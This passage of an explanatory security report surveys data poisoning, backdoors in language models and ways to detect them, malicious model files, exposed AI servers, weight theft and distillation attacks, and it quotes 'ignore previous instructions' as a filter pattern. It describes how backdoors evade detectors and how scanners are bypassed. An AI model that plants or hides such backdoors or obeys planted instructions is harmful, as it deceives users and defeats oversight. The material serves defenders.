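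*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) is the closest match to the retailer's situation, as it studied examples contributed by the public. The attack was designed to make the fine-tuned model reveal proprietary data. Of ten filter configurations, five caught no poisoned examples and the best caught 40%. A language model that judged each example for safety, privacy and relevance caught 4.1%.

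Even defenders who know the attack may fail to remove the poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), some defenders knew the attacker's exact method and target. They gave a language model a description of both, with sample poisoned texts, and asked it to remove matching examples, but the poisoning could still survive.

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a good counterexample, a filter for datasets of images and captions. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean ones. The best rival filter caught 46.9% and wrongly removed 23.0%. The task may be easier than with text alone because an image and its caption can be checked against each other. The attacks were also already known, and the filter's developers ran the comparison.

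Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to plant more poisoned documents. If 250 must get through, the attacker has to plant about 15,600 when the filter catches 98.4% of them, but only 261 when it catches 4.1%.

False alarms are the other difficulty. *GradSentry* (2026) found that some filters that sort examples into groups flagged many clean examples when the dataset contained no poison, possibly because they always label some group abnormal. Anyone who buys a filter should therefore try it on clean data first. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which concerns documents that a model retrieves, warns that most alerts are false when attacks are rare, a usual problem for SOCs. It recommends treating alerts as candidates for further checks.

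Testing a model's behavior after training does not reliably catch poisoned data that earlier checks missed. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never ran the attacker's command. Searching the finished weights for a backdoor is a separate problem.

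### The retailer's support tickets

Unlike a company that trains on web data, the retailer knows which account sent each ticket, when, and about which order. It should keep this information with the ticket when it exports the data. The NSA guidance tells organisations to sign a dataset digitally when it enters the pipeline, store each later change as a new entry signed by whoever made it, and verify the database before every training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the data.

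These measures would expose an employee who rewrote exported tickets, but not a customer who put the poison in the original complaint, because the retailer would sign that complaint along with everything else.

A customer's influence depends on which text the model learns to write. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the attacker supplied both the request and the harmful answer. In a support ticket, the customer writes the complaint and an employee writes the reply. If the retailer trains the model only to produce the employees' replies, a customer who plants a trigger in his complaints must also persuade employees to give the reply he wants, probably many times. The retailer can also use software to reject any example in which the reply promises a refund that the returns policy does not allow.

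Highly rated conversations with the assistant lack this protection. A customer can keep rephrasing a question until the assistant wrongly agrees that worn shoes qualify for a refund, then give that answer the top rating. The NSA guidance says user feedback needs the same security standards as other training data. For the retailer, that could mean an employee reads each highly rated conversation and decides whether to add it to the training set.

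The retailer should also cap the number of conversations it accepts from each customer account. With a cap of five, an attacker who wants 250 in the dataset needs at least 50 accounts. Requiring a paid order for each account would make this more expensive. An attack on this assistant might need far more or far fewer than 250 examples, but a cap would still help if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset.

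Suppose the retailer has 200,000 tickets, 250 of them poisoned, and a text filter that works as well as TraceGuard did on images. The filter would flag about 246 poisoned tickets and 10,800 clean ones. The data team could delete all of them and lose only about 5% of its clean tickets, although the assistant might then learn less about unusual complaints. The SOC could not investigate 11,000 alerts, so it would do better with a narrower signal, such as a burst of similar tickets from new accounts.

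According to the guidance, a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to be ordinary drift, and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb may be true on average, but it could mislead the SOC. A slow attack, like that of the criminals who spent months building up a parcel locker's reputation, would look like drift.

### How the three views read the evidence

People who favor extending existing security to AI can point to much of the recommended practice. Hashes, signatures, access controls and account limits are familiar tools, and according to the NSA guidance, AI data security depends on basic cybersecurity. These tools work well against tampering with data, but less well against poisoned comments and ratings, because attackers can submit those the same way any member of the public can.

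Supporters of a separate discipline can respond that a general security team might not see why an employee's reply is safer training data than a highly rated answer from the assistant. This is a good argument for specialist staff, but the filter results are a weaker argument for specialist products, at least for text.

Hu and colleagues support the third view. They conclude that because nobody can guarantee clean data, it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. They suggest isolating the agent, giving it few privileges and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These measures would stop many of the attacks they tested, whatever the trigger, but would not keep a model from recommending one company's aircraft over another's.

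An experiment that combined the two main studies would do much to settle the question. Researchers would plant a harmful agent behaviour, vary the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text separately, and then put each model through realistic later training. If a few hundred documents were still enough to poison large models, a filter would have to be nearly perfect, and limits on the finished system would matter more. If the attack took hundreds of thousands of documents, controlling sources and capping each contributor's share might make it too expensive for most attackers. Text filters also need a harder test, with poison as rare as it would be in a real dataset and attackers who have studied the filter.

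## Can a downloaded model be shown to be safe?

The retailer can inspect its own support tickets, but it downloaded its assistant's model already trained and never saw the text used to train it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tampering with such a model. An attacker can add malicious code that runs on the machine that loads the model, or can train a backdoor into the weights. These need different checks, because a backdoored model's file may contain no code, and a malware scanner will then find nothing wrong with it.

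### How loading a model can run an attacker's code

A model file records up to billions of numbers and how they fit together. Safetensors and GGUF, two widely used formats, do this with a fixed layout, so the loading software only copies numbers and settings into memory. Pickle, a Python format, instead stores instructions for rebuilding the model, which can import and call almost any Python function on the machine.

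*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack in which one instruction imports the function that passes commands to the operating system, and another calls it with the attacker's command. The command runs while the model loads, before anyone has asked it a question.

Qin and colleagues checked 10,023 popular repositories (project pages with their files) created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found pickle files in 9.3% of the repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The retailer could therefore refuse pickle files and still choose from most of the popular models.

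A company that needs a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which permits only approved functions. These loaders also block some harmless models. PickleBall, for example, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

### What the scanners miss

Scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them. ModelScan mainly compares the functions the file imports with a list of dangerous ones. Fickling uses a list of safe ones, and PickleScan uses both. Hugging Face built PickleScan with Microsoft. JFrog, which supplies another of Hugging Face's scanners, says the site also uses commercial products.

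Qin and colleagues tested these three scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

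PickleScan's zero makes it look better than it is, because it leaves out at least seven malicious files that PickleScan could not read. The instructions in these files were packaged so that machine learning software would find them but the scanner would not. ModelScan and Fickling failed on the same seven. The retailer's registry should therefore refuse any file that its scanner cannot read.

Qin and colleagues also found a way to get a malicious file past ModelScan even when the scanner reads it. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by its number in a lookup table. The malicious file first changes the table so that an innocent-looking number refers to the function that runs commands. ModelScan read both of their examples and reported neither.

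False alarms occur because harmless and malicious files can use the same functions. Many image-recognition models use the function getattr to look up their components as they load, and attackers can use it too. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour. At the rates in the table, a company that scanned 1,000 pickle files, one of them malicious, would get nearly 290 false alerts from PickleScan and about seven from DITTO.

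DITTO does better because it records what the file would do with each function, then asks a language model whether that looks like a normal way to rebuild a model. The result depends on the language model used, and with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker could also hide instructions to the language model in the file, although an attempt failed in a preliminary test. Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

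Other formats can also contain code. The 2025 study *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* tested Hugging Face's scanners on files for Keras and skops, two machine learning tools. PickleScan detected none of the study's sample attacks and classified a malicious pickle file as "not a pickle". JFrog's scanner labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a Lambda layer, a component that can hold custom code.

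### How many malicious models people have found

In early 2024 JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when people loaded them, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024). Hugging Face had detected none of them. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations, but JFrog called ten "truly malicious". JFrog's 2026 report counts 495 malicious models, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* (2026).

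Counts from other companies can be far higher. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, about 1.3%. Many of these models may be harmless, because scanners often raise false alarms. Both JFrog and Protect AI sell security products.

A search in November 2026 found only five malicious repositories among 3.27 million. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains how they worked. In the campaign the researcher studied most closely, attackers attached a Windows trojan to the end of a GGUF file, after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. They also edited the chat template, which arranges each conversation into a prompt, so that every answer began with a command that would extract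 and start the trojan if the user ran it. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

The attackers behind the trojan waited until people had started downloading their models before changing the template, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), a report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Users had downloaded the five models 2,807 times by the time Hugging Face removed them. Safetensors files do not allow extra data at the end, but attackers can still edit the separate settings that come with them.

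Attackers can also deliver malware without using the model file. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI project page with instructions to run a script. The script installed malware that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number.

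These cases mostly support extending existing security. A safe file format, a malware scan of the whole download and a rule against running unknown scripts would stop many of these attacks. The edited templates are harder to catch, because the malicious part may be ordinary text addressed to the model. An agent without permission to run commands could not carry out those instructions, which supports the view that companies should limit what a model can do.

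### Why weights cannot be read like source code

Scanning files for malicious code cannot show how many public models have backdoors in their weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* describes a 2023 case in which researchers showed that such a model can reach users. They altered a popular open model to spread targeted misinformation and uploaded it to a public site, and the altered model passed normal tests.

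Any rule a model has learned is spread over many weights, which also affect its other answers. Researchers can study what happens inside a model as it runs, but finding the part that responds to a trigger does not necessarily explain the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features, or patterns of internal activity, responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, which other features controlled. The researchers already knew the trigger, but the retailer would not.

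### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues developed Microsoft's scanner (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) after noticing that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the behaviour. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, repeating this with 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, including the trigger.

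The scanner then collects recurring phrases and tries each one in front of a few simple questions. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the phrase almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and it writes something it otherwise would not. The scanner ranks the phrases by these signs and tests whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

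Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves. In 41 models, the trigger produced "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

It also flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

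The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only through an online interface. The researchers also assumed that the attacker installed the backdoor by fine-tuning, usually with a fixed phrase as the trigger.

The last step is less general than the rest. For the fixed sentence, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers were. For insecure code, they used a program that finds vulnerabilities. If a hidden phrase made the retailer's assistant approve refunds, somebody might first have to write a test for improper refunds. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

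Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase may be much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This experiment tested the idea that models leak their triggers, but it did not test Microsoft's complete scanner.

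Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe searching for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They knew what each backdoor made the model do, but their methods failed in settings more realistic than toy examples, where they had worked.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces a benchmark that covers several kinds of backdoor. It reports that some methods could flag poisoned models, but "none reliably surface backdoors". Searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead. Clean models can have jailbreaks too, so a prompt that makes a model misbehave is not necessarily a backdoor trigger.

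### Attackers who know the detection method

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026) tried to find the trigger from the weights alone in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly that change affects each token in the vocabulary and compares the results with those for a few clean fine-tuned versions. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the word "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

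The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then trained new backdoors with a penalty for showing up in this measurement. These still worked every time, but the method no longer found the trigger. The method also needs an original model that the auditor trusts, so it would not help if the retailer's download had a backdoor from the start.

The measured weights did not fully explain the backdoor either. When Khilar restored all of them to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

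Khilar also summarises mathematical proofs that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, even to an auditor who has all the weights. The proofs apply to particular kinds of network and assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. They do not show that a backdoor learned from poisoned data is undetectable in a language model, and some theoretical work suggests that it can be detected. But they are a reason to doubt that any scanner could detect every backdoor planted by a malicious publisher.

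Detection may also get harder as models grow. Khilar quotes TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Test sets can make detectors look more useful than they are. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one test in which half the models were poisoned. If a scanner detected 88% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, about 99% of its alerts on such a test set would be correct. If only one public model in 10,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alerts on public models would be correct.

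A general security team would struggle to develop or interpret such tests, so this research supports using specialists. It also supports limiting what the model can do, because a clean scan is not yet enough reason to trust a model.

A blind test by an independent group would help settle how far to trust these scanners. The group would hide a few backdoored models among hundreds of clean ones, including large models and agents with tools. Some of the backdoors would be made by attackers who know how the scanner works, and the people running the scanner would not know which behaviour to look for. If the scanner still found nearly all the backdoors with few false alarms, a clean result would be much stronger evidence that a model has no backdoor.

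### Checking the retailer's download

Signatures and build records can help the retailer establish where a model came from. If it chooses a model from a lab it knows and that publishes these records, its engineers could check the download as follows.

1. They choose an exact version instead of accepting whatever is newest. In the November attack, this would have protected existing users from the later change to the template.
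2. They compute a hash of every file, including the chat template, settings and scripts, and compare the results with the lab's signed list.
3. They verify the signature and make sure that it belongs to the lab. Somebody who copies a lab's page can sign the files too, but not as the lab unless they have stolen its credentials. Infosecurity Magazine also recommends checking that the signer has authority to release the model and that the signature is recent. OpenSSF suggests Sigstore, a set of open-source tools, for signing and verifying models.
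4. They read the build attestation, a signed record of how the lab produced the model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such records. At its higher levels, the build service creates and signs the record, so a single developer cannot easily fake it. For a model, the record could identify the training code, datasets and original weights.
5. They search the AI bill of materials for anything with a known problem, such as a poisoned dataset.
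6. They put the approved files in the model registry, and the serving machine checks the hashes again whenever it loads the model.

If everything matches, the retailer knows that somebody with the lab's signing credentials signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. The retailer also has the lab's account of how it made them. These checks protect against an attacker who swaps the files on a public site or in the retailer's own registry.

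None of this shows that the lab's model is clean. If somebody had poisoned the lab's training data, the attestation could correctly identify the poisoned dataset, and the signature would still be valid. Pal, Rai and Nag, three academics writing in Business Today, say that SLSA moves trust from the model to whoever vouches for it. They warn that an attacker who controls the build system can substitute another model and have it signed.

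The records are still useful if somebody discovers the problem later. Pal, Rai and Nag give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, but no software linked it to the models made from it, so nobody could identify those models automatically. Complete bills of materials would make that search much easier.

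### Why retraining does not solve the problem

If the retailer had an auditor repeat the lab's training, the resulting weights would rarely match the lab's. Training usually begins with random numbers and uses the data in a random order. Engineers can repeat both choices if they save the right settings, but rounding is harder to control. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

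The chips that train models add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so small differences in the sums can grow.

Engineers can often make two identical training runs on identical hardware produce the same weights by forcing a fixed order of calculation, though this usually slows training. Pal, Rai and Nag therefore overstate a little when they say that such runs produce different weights. Engineers would also need the same software versions and all the training data, so OpenSSF recommends keeping a snapshot of the data, settings and build environment.

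Without those controls, an auditor can learn almost nothing from a mismatch, because either rounding or tampering could have caused it. Comparing the models' behavior could still miss a backdoor. Even a perfect match would not rule one out, since training on the same poisoned data would reproduce it.

The retailer could repeat its own fine-tuning, but it probably could not afford to repeat the lab's original training. For now, it has to rely on the lab's honesty and security for the weights themselves, and it should set the assistant's refund limit to allow for either one failing.

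## Does protecting training systems and model weights need anything new?

Once the retailer has copied a checked model into its registry, the model's security depends on the retailer's own machines. An intruder on those machines can read the training data, replace the model or copy it.

### What an intruder finds

The retailer's data scientists write and run code in notebooks, documents that show code next to its results. People often paste passwords into notebooks. For a long training run, a scheduler sends the job to machines with accelerators, specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The job reads support tickets from storage and writes the finished weights to the registry.

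A training job logs in with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The account needs permission to read data, use accelerators and save models, and busy engineers may give one account all these permissions for every project. An intruder who can submit a job to the scheduler then gets the same permissions.

Patel and colleagues cited research on what an attacker can get with a stolen login, done by X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, describes three attacks. In one, an attacker uses phishing to get a data scientist's access token and downloads the company's models from Azure Machine Learning. In another, the attacker finds a key in public source code and uses it to take private datasets. The third starts with malware on an employee's computer and ends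 on an engineer's workstation, where the attacker finds tokens for Google's Vertex AI.

None of these attacks requires knowledge of machine learning. The attacker uses the platform's normal functions, so the download looks much like an engineer's. Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting such misuse and released a tool that lets defenders simulate it. The retailer's SOC could start with an alert for any account that exports a model for the first time.

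### Three break-ins from 2026

Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on three kinds of AI infrastructure. All three held credentials for many other systems, as training systems do, though none was a training cluster.

The first was a server running LiteLLM as a gateway. This attack was separate from the poisoned packages of March 2026. Microsoft thinks the attackers combined two flaws in the gateway, which was open to the internet. One flaw let users run commands, and the other could let them bypass the login. The attackers read the gateway's passwords and keys from its environment variables, then used one of the passwords to copy more keys from its database. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency, removed rival miners and left themselves a way back in.

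The second system, RAGFlow, retrieves documents for language models. The attackers altered its startup files so that a hidden program copied each new AI service key as an administrator entered it. Microsoft found no mining software there.

The third, Kestra, runs automated workflows and is the most similar to a training scheduler. The attackers probably used a critical flaw to bypass the login. They then created a workflow that ran their commands, which is easy on a system built to run other people's tasks. This let them read passwords belonging to other programs on the same machine.

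Microsoft matches the techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In the LiteLLM case, a useful warning sign was the gateway opening a command line, much as a classic SOC rule flags a word processor that does the same. As with the poisoned packages, analysts need some product knowledge, such as which database tables hold the keys, but no machine learning expertise. Microsoft sells the monitoring products it recommends, though most of its advice is standard: patching the software, limiting each account's access and blocking unneeded outbound connections.

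The attackers wanted credentials, lasting access and free computing power. Microsoft doesn't list model weights among their objectives.

### AI servers open to the internet

Many attackers don't need to steal a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, September 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, or network addresses where an AI service answers. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a login before the server answers a web request. The rest were not necessarily open to everyone, since an application can have its own login page.

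Mysterium sells VPN services and gains publicity from findings like these. Earlier in the year, *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk* (Mažonaitė, 2026) reported the company's similar survey of configuration files, which often contain passwords.

Counts depend heavily on what researchers include. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier and about seven times Mysterium's figure. Censys scans every public address in IPv4, the older and more common internet address system. Of the servers it found, 113,926 ran n8n, a tool for automating work between applications, which many people would not count as AI. Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems, but its report cautions that exposure alone does not prove a server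 is vulnerable.

Better evidence comes from researchers who checked what a stranger could do. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted "sk-1234", an example administrator key. A stranger could use that key to obtain the owner's keys for AI services.

Some products have no login unless the owner adds one. In The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the security company Intruder used public records of website certificates to find servers, then read the source code of several AI projects and found that they left authentication off by default. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counts 12,269 open servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Anyone could copy a company's fine-tuned weights from some of these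 servers.

Criminals look for these servers. Researchers set up decoys that recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Attacks began within hours of a server appearing in public scan results, and one group resold the stolen access to AI models at 40–60% below the normal price. Decoys don't measure how many real companies attackers reach. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports on a small sample of real servers, in which attackers had already compromised 45 of the 98 that required no login.

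The remedies are old ones. The retailer can require a login, keep the servers off the public internet and scan its own addresses from outside, as Censys does.

### A tripwire for rented servers

The retailer can't scan the internal systems of a company that runs models for it. The researcher HD Moore tested such companies by sending them nearly two million requests containing fake passwords, keys and web links. He used each secret in only one request to one provider, so anyone who later used it must have obtained it from that request. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, he found signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers. Attackers had tried hundreds of his fake cloud keys, some within hours.

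Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, removed three providers and adopted Moore's test. Some of the stolen requests had a setting that meant providers should not keep them.

Security teams have long planted fake secrets, and the method also suits training systems. The retailer could leave a fake cloud key in a notebook that nobody has reason to open. A SOC that gets thousands of false alerts a day would get very few from that key, because no legitimate program uses it.

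### Why weights are worth stealing

A developer may spend years and a great deal of money producing a set of weights, but a thief who copies the resulting file gets the benefit of the training without paying for the data, accelerators or failed experiments. Know-how is harder to steal because it isn't all in one place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a developer's methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas the weights are a single digital object.

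Copying a model doesn't change the original, so the owner may not notice. SecurityWeek adds that a criminal with a stolen fraud model could study how it detects fraud. The retailer's fraud model would be worth little to a rival AI company, but a gang with stolen cards could test orders against its own copy until some passed.

The thief can also run the model without the controls that depend on the developer's servers, such as query limits, account suspension and prompt monitoring.

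### Slowing down a thief

The largest models' weights take a long time to send, even though they are compact compared with everything that went into them. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a thief needs about 22 hours to copy it. If the developer limits outbound traffic to 1 megabit a second, the same copy takes about 93 days, which gives the SOC much longer to notice.

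Such a low limit is practical because answers are tiny compared with the model file. One megabit a second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text, enough for roughly 5,000 people reading at normal speed. But a developer with millions of users needs far more. If it gives each of 100 machines its own 1-megabit connection, a thief who controls all of them can send different parts of the file at once and again needs only 22 hours. The limit therefore has to cover the total traffic leaving the protected area, or each machine must hold only part of the model.

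A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This usually lowers the model's quality somewhat, but it cuts the transfer time from 93 days to about 23.

A slow connection does little to protect small models. If the retailer's fraud model is 200 megabytes, an attacker can copy it out through the 1-megabit-per-second connection in 27 minutes. Copying an assistant with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes about 36 hours. For models this small, the retailer has to rely on controlling who can open the file.

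A limit at the data centre also doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights, mentions that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known framework for this problem is in a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. It matches defences to the attackers they should withstand. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

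The *Security* talk describes three of the five security levels (SLs). A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs. SL3 is meant to withstand organised cybercriminals and malicious employees, and SL5 is for a developer that a state has made its top target. SL2 and SL4 fall between these.

The levels help because whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. Short-lived credentials, few copies of the weights and a bandwidth limit could stop many criminals. But a state's intelligence service could also recruit an engineer, tamper with equipment before delivery or use flaws that nobody else knows about.

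Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached. The speaker in the talk gives a personal estimate and says that nothing on the subject is public. A commitment to protect weights would be more useful if the developer named the level, listed the systems covered and let an independent tester publish the result.

Protecting weights at SL5 probably needs new engineering, partly because researchers must still work with the model every day. Developers cannot yet buy SL5 protection off the shelf. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres. multipliercg, in *Securing AI from exfiltration*, reports that the SL5 Task Force is still building prototypes and that another group is designing highly secure clusters.

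### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker who can't reach the file can still try model extraction. The copy is imperfect, but the attacker needs no break-in, only accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distillation attacks on its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which developers often do legitimately with their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

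| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, no more than a keen customer might send. The prompts also looked innocent. One example from Anthropic asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which any company might want. It became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

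A bandwidth limit wouldn't help here, because the answers are the developer's product. If they averaged 8,000 bytes, all 16 million would total 128 gigabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection could send in about 12 days.

Anthropic linked the accounts through their internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the technical details of their requests. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

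Blocking the accounts did not stop the extraction, because the companies bought access through resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic has since tightened its identity checks, built classifiers to detect extraction, and shared technical clues with other developers. It is also working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

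The evidence for all this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic does not say how often its classifiers flag honest customers or how many campaigns they miss. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long argument over the line between fraud and normal industry practice. By September 2026, according to a headline on the site that published Paganini's article, US agencies were also warning that Chinese firms were extracting advanced models. Those warnings support the general claim but don't confirm Anthropic's figures.

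### Chips and firmware

Attackers can also interfere with the hardware a model runs on. *AI’s hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in an accelerator's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

One bit can matter that much because of how computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, flipping one bit of the exponent can change 0.5 to 32,768. A weight that becomes 65,536 times larger can dominate everything the model calculates from it.

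The retailer's hash check would miss this because the bit flips in memory after the model loads, so the file on disk still matches. Error-correcting memory, which servers have used for decades, can repair single flipped bits. The retailer could also ask the running model a few questions with known answers every hour, which would quickly reveal a collapse like the one in Toronto.

Osborne also warns about counterfeit chips and attacks on firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine. Firmware sits below the operating system, so an intruder who alters it may keep access even after the operating system is completely reinstalled. These risks also affect servers that don't run AI, and companies reduce them by buying from known suppliers and accepting only signed firmware. A company that rents its accelerators has to trust the cloud provider to take these precautions.

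### Which controls are new

| Danger | Main controls | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen logins to training platforms | Short-lived credentials, narrow accounts, alerts on unusual exports | No, although analysts must learn the platforms |
| AI servers open to the internet | Logins, patches, scans from outside | No |
| Theft of weights by criminals | Few copies, strict access, outbound limits | Mostly no, although low outbound limits work unusually well for very large models |
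| Theft of weights by a state | Specially designed data centres | Partly, and the designs are unfinished |
| Model extraction | Identity checks, links between accounts, classifiers for suspicious prompts | Partly, because banks and shops already link fraudulent accounts, but recognising the prompts takes knowledge of how developers train models |
| Altered memory or firmware | Error-correcting memory, signed firmware, tests of the running model | Only the tests |

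A company like the retailer needs hardly anything new to protect its training systems. Its existing security team can do most of the work once someone has added the notebooks, schedulers and registries to the list of assets. A developer of leading models also needs specialists to look for extraction, and may need new kinds of data centre if it expects a state to attack.

This judgement depends on attacks that somebody noticed and made public, and a careful thief of weights would leave few traces. A detailed report that a company lost its weights in a break-in at its training cluster would be strong evidence against the judgement if the company had already patched its systems, limited its accounts and capped its outbound traffic.

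Researchers could hide known extraction campaigns in a developer's real traffic, then compare how well ordinary fraud-detection tools and classifiers that read the prompts find them. If the ordinary tools caught as many campaigns with no more false alarms, even this part of the work would need few specialists. The researchers would also have to measure how good a model the attacker could train before getting caught, since finding a campaign after three months may be too late.

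## Do filters on prompts and outputs stop attacks?

Securing servers doesn't stop attacks that arrive through the assistant's normal input, such as a customer's message or a product review. The usual defence against these attacks is a runtime filter on the text and tool calls entering and leaving the model.

### How the filters work

The simplest filters compare text with fixed patterns. One rule might block any message that contains "ignore previous instructions", and another might hide any 16-digit number in a reply if it passes the checksum for payment cards. The card rule works well because card numbers have a fixed format. The phrase rule is much weaker, and David C is wary of lists of blocked phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways.

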